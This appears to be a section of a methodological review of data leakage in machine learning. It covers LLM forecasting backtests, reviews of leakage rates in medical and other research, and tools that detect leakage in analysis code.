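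Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several further leaks in backtests, which ask a model to predict events that have already happened. The choice of questions can reveal the answers. One dataset included only questions settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have been settled that early if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this fault, as did at least 10% in another. In a third dataset, generated from news reports, even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in the questions. These figures measure how many questions were faulty or easy to guess, not how much the faults raised any language model's score.

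Search tools can also expose a model to later information. Many forecasting systems let the model search the web for articles from before a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to the years before 2020, and got prominent results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another was an older article about the Electoral College, which probably ranked highly only because the search engine had been updated since. A filter that removes articles containing later information would catch the misdated article but not the older one.

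### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Developers usually publish a model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing should appear in its training data. The standard check for leakage is to compare the model's scores on events before and after this date. If the model does much better on the earlier events, researchers suspect that it has memorised the outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can both flag leakage where there is none and miss leakage that exists. They tested five leading language models only on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the training data should not have included any of the outcomes. They scored forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), and compared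 each model with a crowd of human forecasters. Four of the five models did significantly better against the crowd on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, by up to 0.061, so the check would have flagged all four for leakage.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to recency. A model has more relevant information about events shortly after its cutoff than about later ones, and using that information is legitimate. This fits an older result in *Mind the Gap* (2021), in which language models did worse the longer after their training period a text was written.

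The argument depends on the published cutoffs, which are not always reliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a published cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. They concede that the model could have guessed, because people were already discussing the visit in October. They recommend leaving a few months after the cutoff, whereas Zhang and Stadie left 30 days. But when Zhang and Stadie scored all five models on the same span of dates, the five gaps collapsed, which they take as support for the published cutoffs.

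They also prove that nobody can measure leakage from forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions the backtest contains. If a model's average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.15, its score without leakage could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible value, so leakage could have improved the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. The range is this wide because the proof assumes nothing about how the model's legitimate performance changes over time. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff are not evidence that the test was free of leakage.

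A model does not need to have memorised an outcome completely for leakage to matter. Suppose that its forecast P is a mixture of an honest forecast H and the outcome Y,

P = (1 − w)H + wY,

where w is the weight of the leaked information. The Brier score then falls from (H − Y)² to (1 − w)²(H − Y)². If an event happened and the honest forecast was 0.6, the honest score is 0.16. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.8 and the score 0.04. Half of the leaked information has produced three-quarters of the largest possible gain. The gain is also largest for surprising outcomes, so the share of questions that a model has memorised is a poor guide to the inflation.

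### Proposed remedies for pretrained models

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Zhang and Stadie report earlier findings that such prompts do not stop a model from recalling outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that restricting a backtest to information from before a given date does not remove any leakage in the model's parameters. Researchers can also mask names, for example by replacing a company's name with "Company A". This can work only if the remaining details do not identify the company, but a description of an unusual merger or a year of exact sales figures may well identify it. Masking also removes legitimate information about the company, so a lower score after masking may not be due to leakage alone.

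Better question selection removes some of the other leaks. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping a question only if researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test, which excludes the one about Sudan. For searches, they suggest a fixed archive with reliable dates, and either simple word matching or an older ranking model. They note that a model's release date is a firmer limit on what it could know than its stated cutoff, as long as the developer does not later add new information to its standing instructions.

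One of two methods Zhang and Stadie propose for estimating the remaining leakage is to look for a sudden jump in the model's errors at its training cutoff. Errors should change only gradually with how recent an event is, but the model can't have memorised outcomes from after the cutoff, so a jump there is evidence of leakage. The method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and can underestimate it because little may have been written online about the latest events when the developer stopped collecting text.

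The second method compares the first model with a clean one, whose cutoff came before all the questions. Suppose the first model's Brier score rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, and the clean model's rises from 0.19 to 0.21 over the same dates. This suggests that recency accounts for 0.02 of the first model's 0.06 rise, and leakage for the other 0.04. The clean model doesn't have to be as good as the first, but recency has to affect its performance in the same way. If it is too weak to benefit from recent information, the estimate of leakage will wrongly include the effect of the first model's recency.

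Zhang and Stadie planted leakage in one of two otherwise identical models. The estimators detected it and found none in the clean model. On leading commercial models, the estimators found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models had looked suspicious under the standard check but showed no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested. They could still have leakage on events long before the cutoff, about which text has had more time to accumulate online.

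A model trained only on text up to a certain date avoids the problem when it is tested on later events. Zhang and Stadie object that such a model would have to predate every question in the test, which would make it too outdated to stand in for the current model that researchers want to evaluate. This is a good objection if the aim is to correct a current model's score. It matters less to an economist who wants to know whether news reports could have predicted share prices in a given year, because the older model's result is valid for that model, though it probably understates how well a better model could do.

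Paleka and colleagues consider forecasts of events that have not yet happened the gold standard, although researchers may have to wait months or years for the outcomes. Even then, a claim that a model matches human forecasters can be circular, because many questions come from prediction markets and the model may have found the market's current probability online and copied it.

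## Literature reviews: how many studies declare a split and keep to it

A re-analysis can take months, and re-analysts tend to pick papers with surprising results. Reviewers who want an error rate for a whole field instead collect every paper that meets set criteria and judge from each paper's description of its analysis whether test data could have influenced the model. They can cover hundreds of papers this way, but they miss errors visible only in the code.

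Three groups of reviewers asked roughly the same question, whether each person's data had stayed in one set, and got very different answers. Brookshire and colleagues, who also ran the experiments on EEG segments, found that 27% of EEG studies had clearly done so. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, rated 61% of studies as having a low risk of leakage. For AI in brain and spine imaging, the figure was 93% in the review by Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*

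Other reviewers counted specific faults. Mao, Liu and colleagues looked for pre-processing before the split in studies of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery (*Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, 2026). Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar looked for features that reveal the diagnosis (*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, 2026). Andaur Navarro and colleagues judged how 152 clinical studies handled overfitting (*Risk of bias in studies on prediction models developed using supervised machine learning techniques*, 2021).

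Other reviews recorded what researchers reported or how they validated their models. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) covered the most papers. *A scoping review and quality assessment of machine learning techniques* (Tu, Zierow and colleagues, 2025) examined studies that link risks around the time of birth to children's later development. *Assessing supervised machine learning practice in urban water networks* (Oberascher, Brentan and colleagues, 2026) examined work on water supply and drainage.

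The table also includes reviews of law by Medvedeva and colleagues and of computer security by Arp and colleagues. Their figures come from Kapoor and Narayanan's running list on the website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which gives the year of each review but not the years the review covers. The first six rows count studies that followed good practice, and the last five count studies with faults.

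| Field | Review | Years covered | Papers | What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, deep learning | Brookshire and colleagues | From 2018 | 63 | Each person clearly in one set only | 17 (27%) |
| Alzheimer's, deep learning | Young and colleagues | 2016–2024 | 44 | Low risk of leakage | 27 (61%) |
| Clinical neuroimaging | Sulaimanov and colleagues | 2025 | 91 | Low risk of leakage | 85 (93%) |
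| Alzheimer's, all methods | Menezes and colleagues | 2016–2026 | 278 | Test on an independent group of people | About 4% |
| Child development | Tu and colleagues | To January 2025 | 16 predictive, of 60 | Training, validation and test split reported | "Typically"; no count |
| Urban water networks | Oberascher and colleagues | Recent literature | Over 100 | Steps such as scaling or automatic tuning documented | About a third |
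| Aortic dissection | Mao and colleagues | 2021–2025 | 40 | Features selected or gaps filled on all data before the split | 25 (63%) |
| Kidney disease | Hossain and colleagues | 2021–2025 | 19 | High score for improper features | 14 (74%) |
| Clinical prediction | Andaur Navarro and colleagues | 2018–2019 | 152 | Overfitting assessed improperly | 59 (39%) |
| Law | Medvedeva and colleagues | Review from 2023 | 171 | Improper features, temporal leakage or dependent samples | 156 (91%) |
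| Computer security | Arp and colleagues | Review from 2022 | 30 | No test set, pre-processing on all data, improper features or other faults | 22 (73%) |

### How reviewers treat silence

Many papers don't describe how the data were split, so reviewers need a rule for classifying them. Suppose that 40 of 100 papers describe a split by patient, 20 describe a split by image, which counts as a failure, and 40 don't describe the split. The reported failure rate will be 60% if reviewers count the unclear papers as failures and 20% if they assume those papers split the data correctly.

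Brookshire and colleagues counted an unreported method of splitting as a failure. If a paper described cutting recordings into segments but did not mention keeping each person's segments together, they recorded a split by segment. They put 39 of the 63 studies in this group. Three more had split both by segment and by person, and four were unclear because the reviewers could not tell whether the team had used segments at all. The rule is reasonable, since common software splits rows at random unless the researcher specifies otherwise. But some of the teams that did not report their method will have split by person, and the published table does not show how many of the 39 studies left it unreported.

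The 39 also include studies that trained a separate model for each patient, which fail only as evidence about new patients.

Young and colleagues rated a study as low risk only with explicit confirmation that the data were split by person. They rated 11 studies as moderate risk because the description was incomplete, and six as high risk, for instance because the team had split brain scans by slice or had no held-out data. The share of failures is therefore 14% if only the high-risk studies count and 39% if the moderate-risk ones count too.

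Sulaimanov and colleagues also relied on written descriptions. They rated a paper low-risk if it clearly separated its sets by patient or by hospital. Of the remaining six studies, they rated two moderate-risk, three unclear, and one high-risk or unclear. Even if all six count as failures, the rate is 7%, compared with 73% for the EEG studies under the same strict rule. Most of the difference between the two reviews therefore cannot be due to how they counted papers that didn't say how they split their data.

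A study rated "low risk" may still have leakage between its training and test data. A team can separate its patients correctly and still use all of them to select features or rescale images. The neuroimaging reviewers rated pre-processing before the split as high risk, but could do so only where a paper described the order of the steps. They concede that they cannot exclude subtler leakage that the papers did not mention.

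The low-risk Alzheimer's studies have a similar gap. Young and colleagues report that 89% of studies, or about 39 of the 44, gave no criteria for early stopping, so at least 22 of the 27 low-risk studies gave none. Some of those teams may have trained for a fixed number of passes, which is harmless. Others may have stopped when the network did best on the people in the test set, an error that greatly inflated accuracy in the EEG experiments of Del Pup and colleagues.

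The aortic dissection review has the opposite weakness. Mao and colleagues say that 25 of 40 teams selected features or filled in missing values before splitting their data, and cite their table of each study's methods as evidence. The table lists how each team filled in missing values, selected features and validated its model, but not in what order. Unless the reviewers took the order from the papers themselves, they may have counted some teams as failures only because those teams didn't report it.

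Of the 32 studies that reported rescaling, 25 did not state that the team had computed the scaling values from the training data alone. The reviewers call this a concern rather than an error. Rescaling on all the data is also less serious than selecting features on all the data, since it had almost no effect in the experiments on tabular data.

Missing details are even harder to interpret in the urban water review, where only about a third of the articles documented steps such as feature scaling or automatic tuning. A team that did not mention scaling may have done it without reporting it, or may not have done it at all, since many tree-based models do not need it. The summary figures show how little readers can check, but they do not include a count of data splits, so they cannot show how many studies failed to separate their data.

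### Which papers qualify

The neuroimaging rate is probably much higher because of how the reviewers found their papers. Sulaimanov and colleagues searched PubMed for studies of AI and medical imaging that matched at least one of five terms: bias, external validation, generalizability, reproducibility and data leakage. Researchers who use these words are more likely to have thought about how to test a model, so the search favoured careful papers.

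The effect seems clearest in the share of studies that tested a model on outside data. That share was 76% in the neuroimaging review, 16% among the deep-learning studies of Alzheimer's disease and about 4% in the wider Alzheimer's review. Among the aortic dissection studies it was 18% (seven of 40), and five of those seven used only later patients from the same hospital. The aortic studies date from 2021 to 2025, so the neuroimaging papers being newer is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

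A high rate of external validation would also raise the share of studies rated low-risk. Patients from another hospital are rarely in the training data, so a team that tests its finished model on them has usually kept training and test patients separate automatically. The neuroimaging reviewers found that low-risk ratings were most common among studies with external data. External validation is good practice, but low-risk ratings that result from it are little guide to studies that have to divide a single dataset.

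Eligibility rules can also keep a review from counting papers that don't describe their data handling. Young and colleagues accepted only papers with enough detail to assess it. Menezes and colleagues had a similar rule, but none of the 288 exclusions they list was for lack of detail. They found that about 31% of their 278 studies had cut images into slices or patches, and that few of the neural-network studies among these reported keeping each person's images together. Reviews of research on the same disease can therefore describe the literature as mostly low-risk or as mostly impossible to judge.

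The share of studies that declare a split also depends on which studies a reviewer counts. Tu and colleagues found 60 machine-learning studies of child development, but only 16 were meant to predict anything. In the other 44, researchers used machine learning to describe associations, such as those between metals in a mother's blood and her child's test scores, and typically did not test predictions. A reviewer who counted all 60 could correctly report that most had no test set, but this would be misleading because a study with no claim of predictive accuracy does not need one.

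### Which faults the reviewers looked for

The most likely mistakes differ between fields because their data are structured differently. An EEG study may have 150 segments per person, so a random split of segments almost guarantees that the same people will be on both sides of the split. A typical study of aortic dissection has one row per patient, so randomly splitting the rows also separates the patients. Most of the aortic studies would probably pass the test that 46 of the 63 EEG studies did not clearly pass. The main risk in data with one row per patient is pre-processing, which the EEG reviewers did not examine.

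Reviews of the same field can also report different error rates because one checks for more kinds of error. The list on *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* includes two reviews of radiology. Roberts and colleagues (2021) found problems in 16 of 62 papers (26%), and Gidwani and colleagues (2022) found them in 39 of 50 (78%). Both reviews list missing test sets and unrepresentative samples as faults. The 2021 review adds duplicates, while the 2022 review adds improper features and two steps performed on all the data, pre-processing and feature selection.

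The figures for law and computer security both count cases of improper features, which a clean split does not remove, so neither figure is a rate of failed splits.

Some faults also depend on the claim being made. Mao and colleagues criticise 12 of 15 studies with a time component for using random cross-validation. They argue that the models could use future information to predict the past. This is a danger if treatment changed during the study and the model is meant for later patients. But if each patient appears once and the model uses only measurements from before the outcome, a random split does not reveal that patient's future. Without evidence of change over time, the 12 studies' tests are weaker than they could have been, but their scores are not necessarily inflated.

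### Declared splits and validation methods

Few reviewers count how many papers declare separate training, validation and test sets. Tu and colleagues write that the predictive studies "typically reported" such a split, but they give no number. Sulaimanov and colleagues say that almost all the studies they reviewed described their splits explicitly, but this result is subject to the same selection as their other figures. Kim and colleagues' earlier survey of diagnostic imaging found that 68 of 201 papers had no held-out test data, so at most two-thirds could have had all three sets.

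Reviewers more often record the validation method. Menezes and colleagues found that ordinary cross-validation was the most common method in the Alzheimer's studies they reviewed, and that nested cross-validation occurred only 11 times in 278 studies. A team needs the nested form only if it also uses cross-validation to choose a model and has no further test set, so the count doesn't show how many teams tuned and scored on the same folds. It does show that few used the standard method of avoiding this.

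Half of the aortic dissection studies used cross-validation, 16 held out part of their data, and four used bootstrapping, which trains on repeated random samples drawn with replacement. Some studies combined these methods. The two studies with no validation reported AUCs of 0.959 and 0.990.

Mao and colleagues then included one of these two scores in a meta-analysis of nine models that predict early death. It was the highest AUC of the nine, 0.959, and came from a study without validation. Leaving that study out lowered the pooled AUC from 0.891 to 0.880. The change is small because the study is one of nine, but averaging would not remove an error that most of the studies shared. The reviewers warn that their pooled scores are likely to be optimistic.

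Andaur Navarro and colleagues used PROBAST, a checklist for the risk of bias in prediction studies, and judged that 59 of the 152 clinical models (39%) had not been properly assessed for overfitting. This judgement covers how a team tested its model and corrected for optimism, so the figure is not a count of leaks. A study can fail on this point without letting any test data into training, and may pass even if it prepared its data before splitting them.

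### What the cross-field tally measures

Kapoor and Narayanan instead count the papers that reviewers have already found to be affected by leakage. Their 2023 article reported 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 648 affected papers from 41 sources in 30 fields. One source, the review of law, accounts for 156 of these papers, almost a quarter. The count grows when somebody reviews another field, so its rise is not evidence that leakage is becoming more common.

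The tally of affected papers cannot be converted into an overall rate because only 20 of the 41 sources give the number of papers examined. Those 20 found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. Without the review of law papers, the figure is 404 of 843, or 48%. Rates in individual reviews range from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in reviews of satellite imaging and of research on family relations. The other 21 sources contribute 88 affected papers, and seven of them describe only one each.

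Even the 55% is not an estimate for science as a whole, because two kinds of selection push it up. Kapoor and Narayanan collected papers that report failures, so a review that found no leakage would not be on their list. Reviewers are also more likely to examine a field when they suspect a problem there.

The tally is best treated as a lower bound on the number of affected papers, because nobody has reviewed most fields and most reviewers of the listed fields read only the text of the papers. There is also a small risk of overcounting. The total of 648 is exactly the sum of the 41 counts, so a paper that two reviewers criticised would count twice, and neuroimaging alone has three entries. Reviewers who count a paper as failing because it doesn't describe its data split may also include some sound papers. These errors are probably small compared with the number of affected papers that nobody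 has examined.

### Do leaky studies report higher accuracy?

Reviewers often support their concerns by showing that studies with poor methods report better results. In the review by Young and colleagues, mean accuracy was 78.5% in the 27 low-risk studies, 91.3% in the 11 moderate-risk ones and 97.1% in the six high-risk ones. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 90% in the low-risk group and from 95% to 99% in the high-risk group, with no overlap. The reviewers conclude that leakage inflates results in the field more than any other factor.

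Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in the tasks. It is much easier to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people than from people with mild cognitive impairment, an intermediate stage. Menezes and colleagues cite one study with an accuracy of 98.7% on the easier task and 73.8% on the harder one, a difference of about 25 points. If every high-risk study had attempted the easier task and three-quarters of the low-risk studies the harder one, a difference of that size would produce the whole 18.6-point gap between the two groups without any leakage.

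That is an extreme case, and Young's team does not compare the risk groups within a single task. The risk groups may also differ in the type of data used. Mean accuracy was 84.2% for studies using structural brain scans and 91.3% for the four using EEG. The EEG studies may have scored higher because of leakage, smaller samples or a real advantage, and comparing averages cannot separate these explanations.

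The studies' reported accuracy may also have influenced their ratings. The reviewers don't report hiding it from the raters, and their definition of high risk leaves room for judgement because it includes several methodological problems that together "would be expected to inflate performance". A rater who has just read that a small study was 98% accurate may look harder for a flaw.

The low-risk range of 66–90% comes from a mixture of tasks, so it is a poor guide to what is achievable on the easiest one, distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. In the wider Alzheimer's review, studies of that task had a median accuracy of about 93.5%, and about 71% of them exceeded 90%. If 90% were the true ceiling for the task, most of these results would have to be inflated. That is possible, since few papers say that they kept each person's images together.

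The kidney-disease review has a similar comparison. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 19 studies a leakage score,

L = 2D + P + 2T.

D is 1 if the features include a test that defines the disease, such as blood creatinine. P runs from 0 to 2 and measures how closely other features stand in for those tests. T is 1 if a feature dates from after the diagnosis. Studies with a score of 3 or more formed the high-leakage group. Their mean accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 80.2% for the other five studies, a difference of 15.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 24.4).

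The reviewers did not score how teams had split their data, and they found no features dated after the diagnosis, so all the points in these scores came from improper features. The comparison therefore cannot support a claim about failed splits.

The comparison is also weak evidence about improper features. Eight of the 14 high-leakage studies used the same public dataset of 400 people from India, and none of the low-leakage studies did. The groups therefore differ in their patients as well as their features, and the confidence interval is calculated as if the eight studies of the same people were independent. In at least two other high-leakage studies, researchers measured creatinine before the outcome. A doctor predicting which patients will develop kidney disease can properly use their current creatinine level, so these studies may not have had any leakage.

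Hossain's team also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect. They trained four models without the tests that define the disease, and accuracy was already between 92.5% and 97.5%. Adding those tests raised it by 1.25 to 7.5 points. All the accuracies are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 test patients, a fifth of the Indian dataset. If that was the test set, the models classified only one to six more patients correctly.

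The gains were limited because the models had little room to improve, so improper features could add more on a harder dataset. But the clean models were at least 12 points more accurate than those in the average low-leakage study. If the experiment did use the Indian dataset, its patients are easy to classify, and much of the 15-point difference between the groups of studies comes from the choice of data.

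The pattern was reversed in the aortic dissection review. Among models that predict early death, the pooled AUC was 0.86 for four studies that only held out part of their data and 0.92 for two that also tested on later patients. Mao and colleagues see this as support for thorough validation. But with only two studies in the second group, it is at least as likely that those studies had better features or patients whose outcomes were easier to predict.

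Comparisons between published Alzheimer's studies thus show an effect in the same direction as the experiments, but they cannot measure its size. Yagis and colleagues held the people, scans and networks constant, so the 28-point drop they found for one network is much better evidence than the 18.6-point gap between groups of papers. Very high accuracy is a good reason to check how a team split its data, but it does not prove that the team split it badly.

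### Has practice improved?

Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, which they attribute to growing awareness of leakage. But only three studies date from 2016–2019, so the first figure is two studies out of three, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 99%. The second figure can only be two out of 21, with an interval from about 1% to 30%.

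The remaining studies make the trend look even weaker. Six studies were high-risk in total, which leaves two among the 20 from 2020, 2021 and 2024, or 10%, almost the same as in 2022–2023. The whole decline is therefore between the three early papers and all the later ones. If the reviewers had rated one of those three papers differently, the starting figure would have been 33% or 100%.

The share of studies that split their data by person rose from one in three to 15 of 21 (71%). If the 27 low-risk studies are the ones that split by person, then 11 of the other 20 (55%) did so. With groups of about 20, chance could easily produce an increase from 55% to 71%.

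The same review reports that the share of studies using external validation stayed at about 15–20% in every period. This can't be right for 2016–2019, because the review has only three papers from those years, and one paper would already be 33%. The review also includes only one study from after 2023, so it can't be used to judge current practice.

Menezes and colleagues reviewed enough papers for a better comparison, although they tracked validation methods rather than leakage. Between 2016–2017 and 2024–2025, the share of studies using ordinary cross-validation fell from 63.0% to 40.4%, while the share using a single held-out set rose from 18.5% to 44.7%. They suggest that researchers are avoiding having to train large neural networks many times, and they see the change as a sign that validation has not kept up with the models.

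The change did not clearly make separation worse. A held-out set that the team uses only once gives an unbiased score, while cross-validation that also guides tuning does not. But the score is less precise when the held-out set is small. About 40% of the studies had fewer than 200 participants, so holding out a fifth would leave fewer than 40 test cases. A held-out set also doesn't prevent leakage if the team splits by slice rather than by participant, or uses the set repeatedly. Researchers changed how they test, but these figures don't measure whether they became better at keeping the sets apart.

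Sulaimanov and colleagues see progress in neuroimaging, contrasting their 76% rate of external validation with rates of 6–10% in earlier reviews. However, their search terms included "external validation" and they covered a single year, so they cannot tell whether practice changed or their search found different papers. The 18% rate in the aortic dissection studies suggests that any improvement has not reached all of medicine.

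The medical reviews in Kapoor and Narayanan's list do not show steady improvement over time. Bouwmeester and colleagues reported in 2012 that 27 of 71 papers (38%) had no separate test data. Akay and colleagues found the same fault in 27 of 65 papers (42%) in 2023, and Kwong and colleagues in 3 of 15 (20%) in 2024. The reviewers chose different kinds of papers, which alone could explain the differences. To measure a trend, reviewers would have to draw papers at random from each year, apply the same rules to all, and hide the dates and scores from the raters.

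## Audits of analysis code

Researchers who rescale their data before splitting it can truthfully report the same 75/25 split as researchers who split first, so readers can tell the order of the steps only from the code.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much code and run logs help an auditor detect leakage. They assembled 200 examples of research by AI systems, half with leakage, and asked a language model to identify the leaky ones. The model was right 45.5% of the time with only the finished paper, slightly worse than guessing, and 80% of the time with the code and logs. The poor result from papers alone was almost inevitable, because the researchers had planted the leakage by editing the code and logs, which would leave no trace in the paper. But an error that researchers never notice leaves no trace in a real paper either. Even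 with the code and logs, the model missed 17% of the leaky examples and wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones.

### Tracing rows through a script

The following Python script analyses the invented hospital data, with 120 patients, 20 of them sick.

```
1  data = read_csv("patients.csv")
2  X, y = data[measurements], data["disease"]
3  X = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)
4  X, y = SMOTE().fit_resample(X, y)
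5  X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
6  model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
7  model.score(X_test, y_test)
```

Line 3 rescales each measurement using its mean and spread. Line 4 adds 80 artificial sick patients, each interpolated between two real ones, bringing the total to 200 rows. Line 5 puts 50 random rows in the test set and the other 150 in the training set.

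If patient 7, who is sick, ends up in the test set, this patient's measurements have already slightly changed all 150 training rows, because line 3 included them in the means. Line 4 may also have created an artificial patient halfway between patients 7 and 12, and that row may be in the training set. In that case, the model has learned from patient 7 in two ways before line 7 tests it on that patient.

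Static analysis can detect leakage between training and test data without running the script or seeing the data. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that traces how each variable in a script derives from earlier ones and labels each step by what it does to rows. Computing a mean combines rows, so it can carry information from one patient to another, whereas taking a logarithm cannot because it handles each row separately. SMOTE makes new rows from existing ones, and a later random split can put a new row in one set and the rows it was made from in the other.

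The program finds the commands that train and score a model and traces their data back through the script. In this script, the training and test rows both come from a table that line 3 rescaled as a whole, so the program reports pre-processing leakage. Both also come from the output of SMOTE on line 4, so it reports overlap between the sets. The team can remove both faults by splitting the data first, then fitting the scaler and applying SMOTE on the training rows only.

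Repeated testing is harder to detect, because scripts use the same command to score validation data and test data. Yang's program treats any data scored more than once as validation data. If no model in the script then has its own test data, the program reports repeated testing.

### Leakage in public notebooks

Yang and colleagues ran their program on notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. They collected every notebook from 81,026 repositories created in September 2021 on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and kept the 107,603 that used one of three machine-learning libraries. They added 670 notebooks from two Kaggle competitions. The table shows how many notebooks the program flagged.

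| Notebooks | Number | Pre-processing | Overlap | Repeated testing | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from GitHub | 107,603 | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| Popular | 920 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| Coursework | 7,576 | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 33.0% |
| Kaggle | 670 | 56% | – | – | – |

Kaggle competitors do not have the test labels, so the other two faults cannot occur in their notebooks. Competitors often join the training and test files before pre-processing, which can help them in a competition with a fixed test set.

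The overall leakage rate of 29.6% is probably too low. Only 65.3% of the GitHub notebooks train a model, and among those the rate would be about 45%. The program also misses errors. One of the researchers checked 100 random notebooks by hand and found leakage in 40. The program could read 94 of the 100 and raised 41 warnings, of which 40 were right, a precision of 97.6%. It found 40 of the 59 real faults, a recall of 67.8%. Most of the faults it missed were repeated testing. Its true recall may be lower, because the researchers reconsidered the hand-made labels only where the program's results differed from them. This changed the labels of seven notebooks, but it would not have caught faults missed by both the program and the hand check.

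These faults are also easy to miss. On average, 293 lines of code separated the source of a pre-processing leak from the line that trained the model.

The rates are a poor guide to how much leakage inflates measured performance. Scaling was among the most common sources of pre-processing leakage, and Roth found that scaling on all the data leaves the AUC unchanged on average. When Yang and colleagues experimented with some of the notebooks, accuracy often changed little or not at all. Yet in their demonstration, selecting features before the split gave 76% accuracy on random labels. The program gives the same kind of warning for scaling and feature selection. Overlap is usually more serious, and 8.0% of trained models were scored only on data that overlapped with their training data.

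A warning about repeated testing can be a false alarm if the team kept its real test set in another file. An audit can also miss repeated testing if a researcher reruns a notebook cell 20 times with different settings, because the saved notebook has only the last version.

Notebooks on GitHub include homework, hobby projects and experiments that nobody meant to publish, so these rates are not estimates for published research. The lower rates in popular notebooks and tutorials suggest that experienced authors make fewer of these mistakes, but these notebooks and tutorials are not research papers either. Most published papers share no code, which rules out a similar audit of the literature. Unusually, most of the civil war studies shared theirs.

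### Newer detectors

*Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning* (Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković) describes a program that tries to prove that a script has no leakage. The program works with descriptions of the data, such as "rows 0 to 50 of this file, rescaled", instead of the data themselves. A script passes if no single input row can affect both the training data and the test data.

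In an example with four rows, the values are 3, 9, 9 and 9, and the first two rows are for training. Rescaling all four together to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 1, 1 and 1. If the first value changes to 9, all four rescaled values become 0, so the script fails because changing one row changed both sets. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because it also rejects the correct practice of rescaling test patients with the training mean. A change to one training patient would change that mean, and so change both sets.

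Urban's program raised 27 alarms in 2,111 notebooks from four Kaggle competitions. Four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them genuine, a precision of 93% (95% confidence interval about 76% to 99%). Urban and colleagues did not measure recall, and it may be low. The genuine alarms came from at most 16 notebooks, less than 1% of the total, whereas Yang's program flagged 56% of its Kaggle notebooks for pre-processing leaks alone. Part of the gap arises because Yang's team chose competitions that need a lot of pre-processing. But Urban's program also could not find leaks spread over chains of more than five cells, and the notebooks averaged 24 cells. Urban and colleagues prove that, for a simplified programming language, their method misses no leaks, but the working program supports only part of Python.

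Some correct warnings concern trivial leaks. In one notebook, an off-by-one error in splitting the table put a single row in both sets.

Two further tools make Yang's program easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (2025) adds it to a code editor, and *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to notebooks. Truong and colleagues relied on Yang's accuracy figures instead of measuring their own, and tried their tool on 31 files and with three students. The tool also suggests corrections, which need checking. One corrected script printed in the paper would not run because it splits a table that it has not yet created.

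Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, trained models to recognise leakage instead of writing rules for it. They labelled 1,904 short pieces of Kaggle code, 115 of them leaky, and compared three approaches. For transfer learning, they further trained CodeBERT, a network pretrained on computer code, on the labelled pieces. For active learning, they also used the network to select pieces for labelling, choosing those it classified with the least certainty, which cut the number of labels needed by more than half. For low-shot prompting, they gave a GPT model a definition of leakage and a few examples.

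| Detector | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 94 notebooks | 97.6% | 67.8% |
| Urban and colleagues | 2,111 notebooks | 93% | Not measured |
| Transfer learning | 381 pieces of code | 83% | 64% |
| Active learning | 381 pieces of code | 86% | 70% |
| Prompting with three examples per class | 381 pieces of code | 19% | 52% |

The detectors were tested on different code, so the table cannot show which is best. Alturayeif and Hassine did not run Yang's program on their data. They say earlier tools were unavailable, although Yang's team had published its program and Truong's team built on it. Active and transfer learning differ in recall by six points, which is only one or two pieces of code. Every recall figure from a single run is a multiple of 4%, which implies that the test set had about 25 leaky pieces.

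Newer models are much better at reading code than the GPT model, which dates from about 2023, but low precision is hard to avoid when leakage is rare. The newer model that Luo and colleagues used as an auditor caught 83% of leaky examples and wrongly flagged 22% of clean ones. If only 6% of the examples had been leaky, as in Alturayeif and Hassine's data, its precision would also have been about 19%.

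The active-learning result shows why readers need the code. Training stopped when a score that combines precision and recall no longer improved. The paper describes only a training set and a test set. It states that the test set played no part in any decision, but it does not identify which data were used to calculate that score. If the test set was used, the study made the early-stopping error and its 70% recall may be slightly inflated. A reader could check this in the released code.

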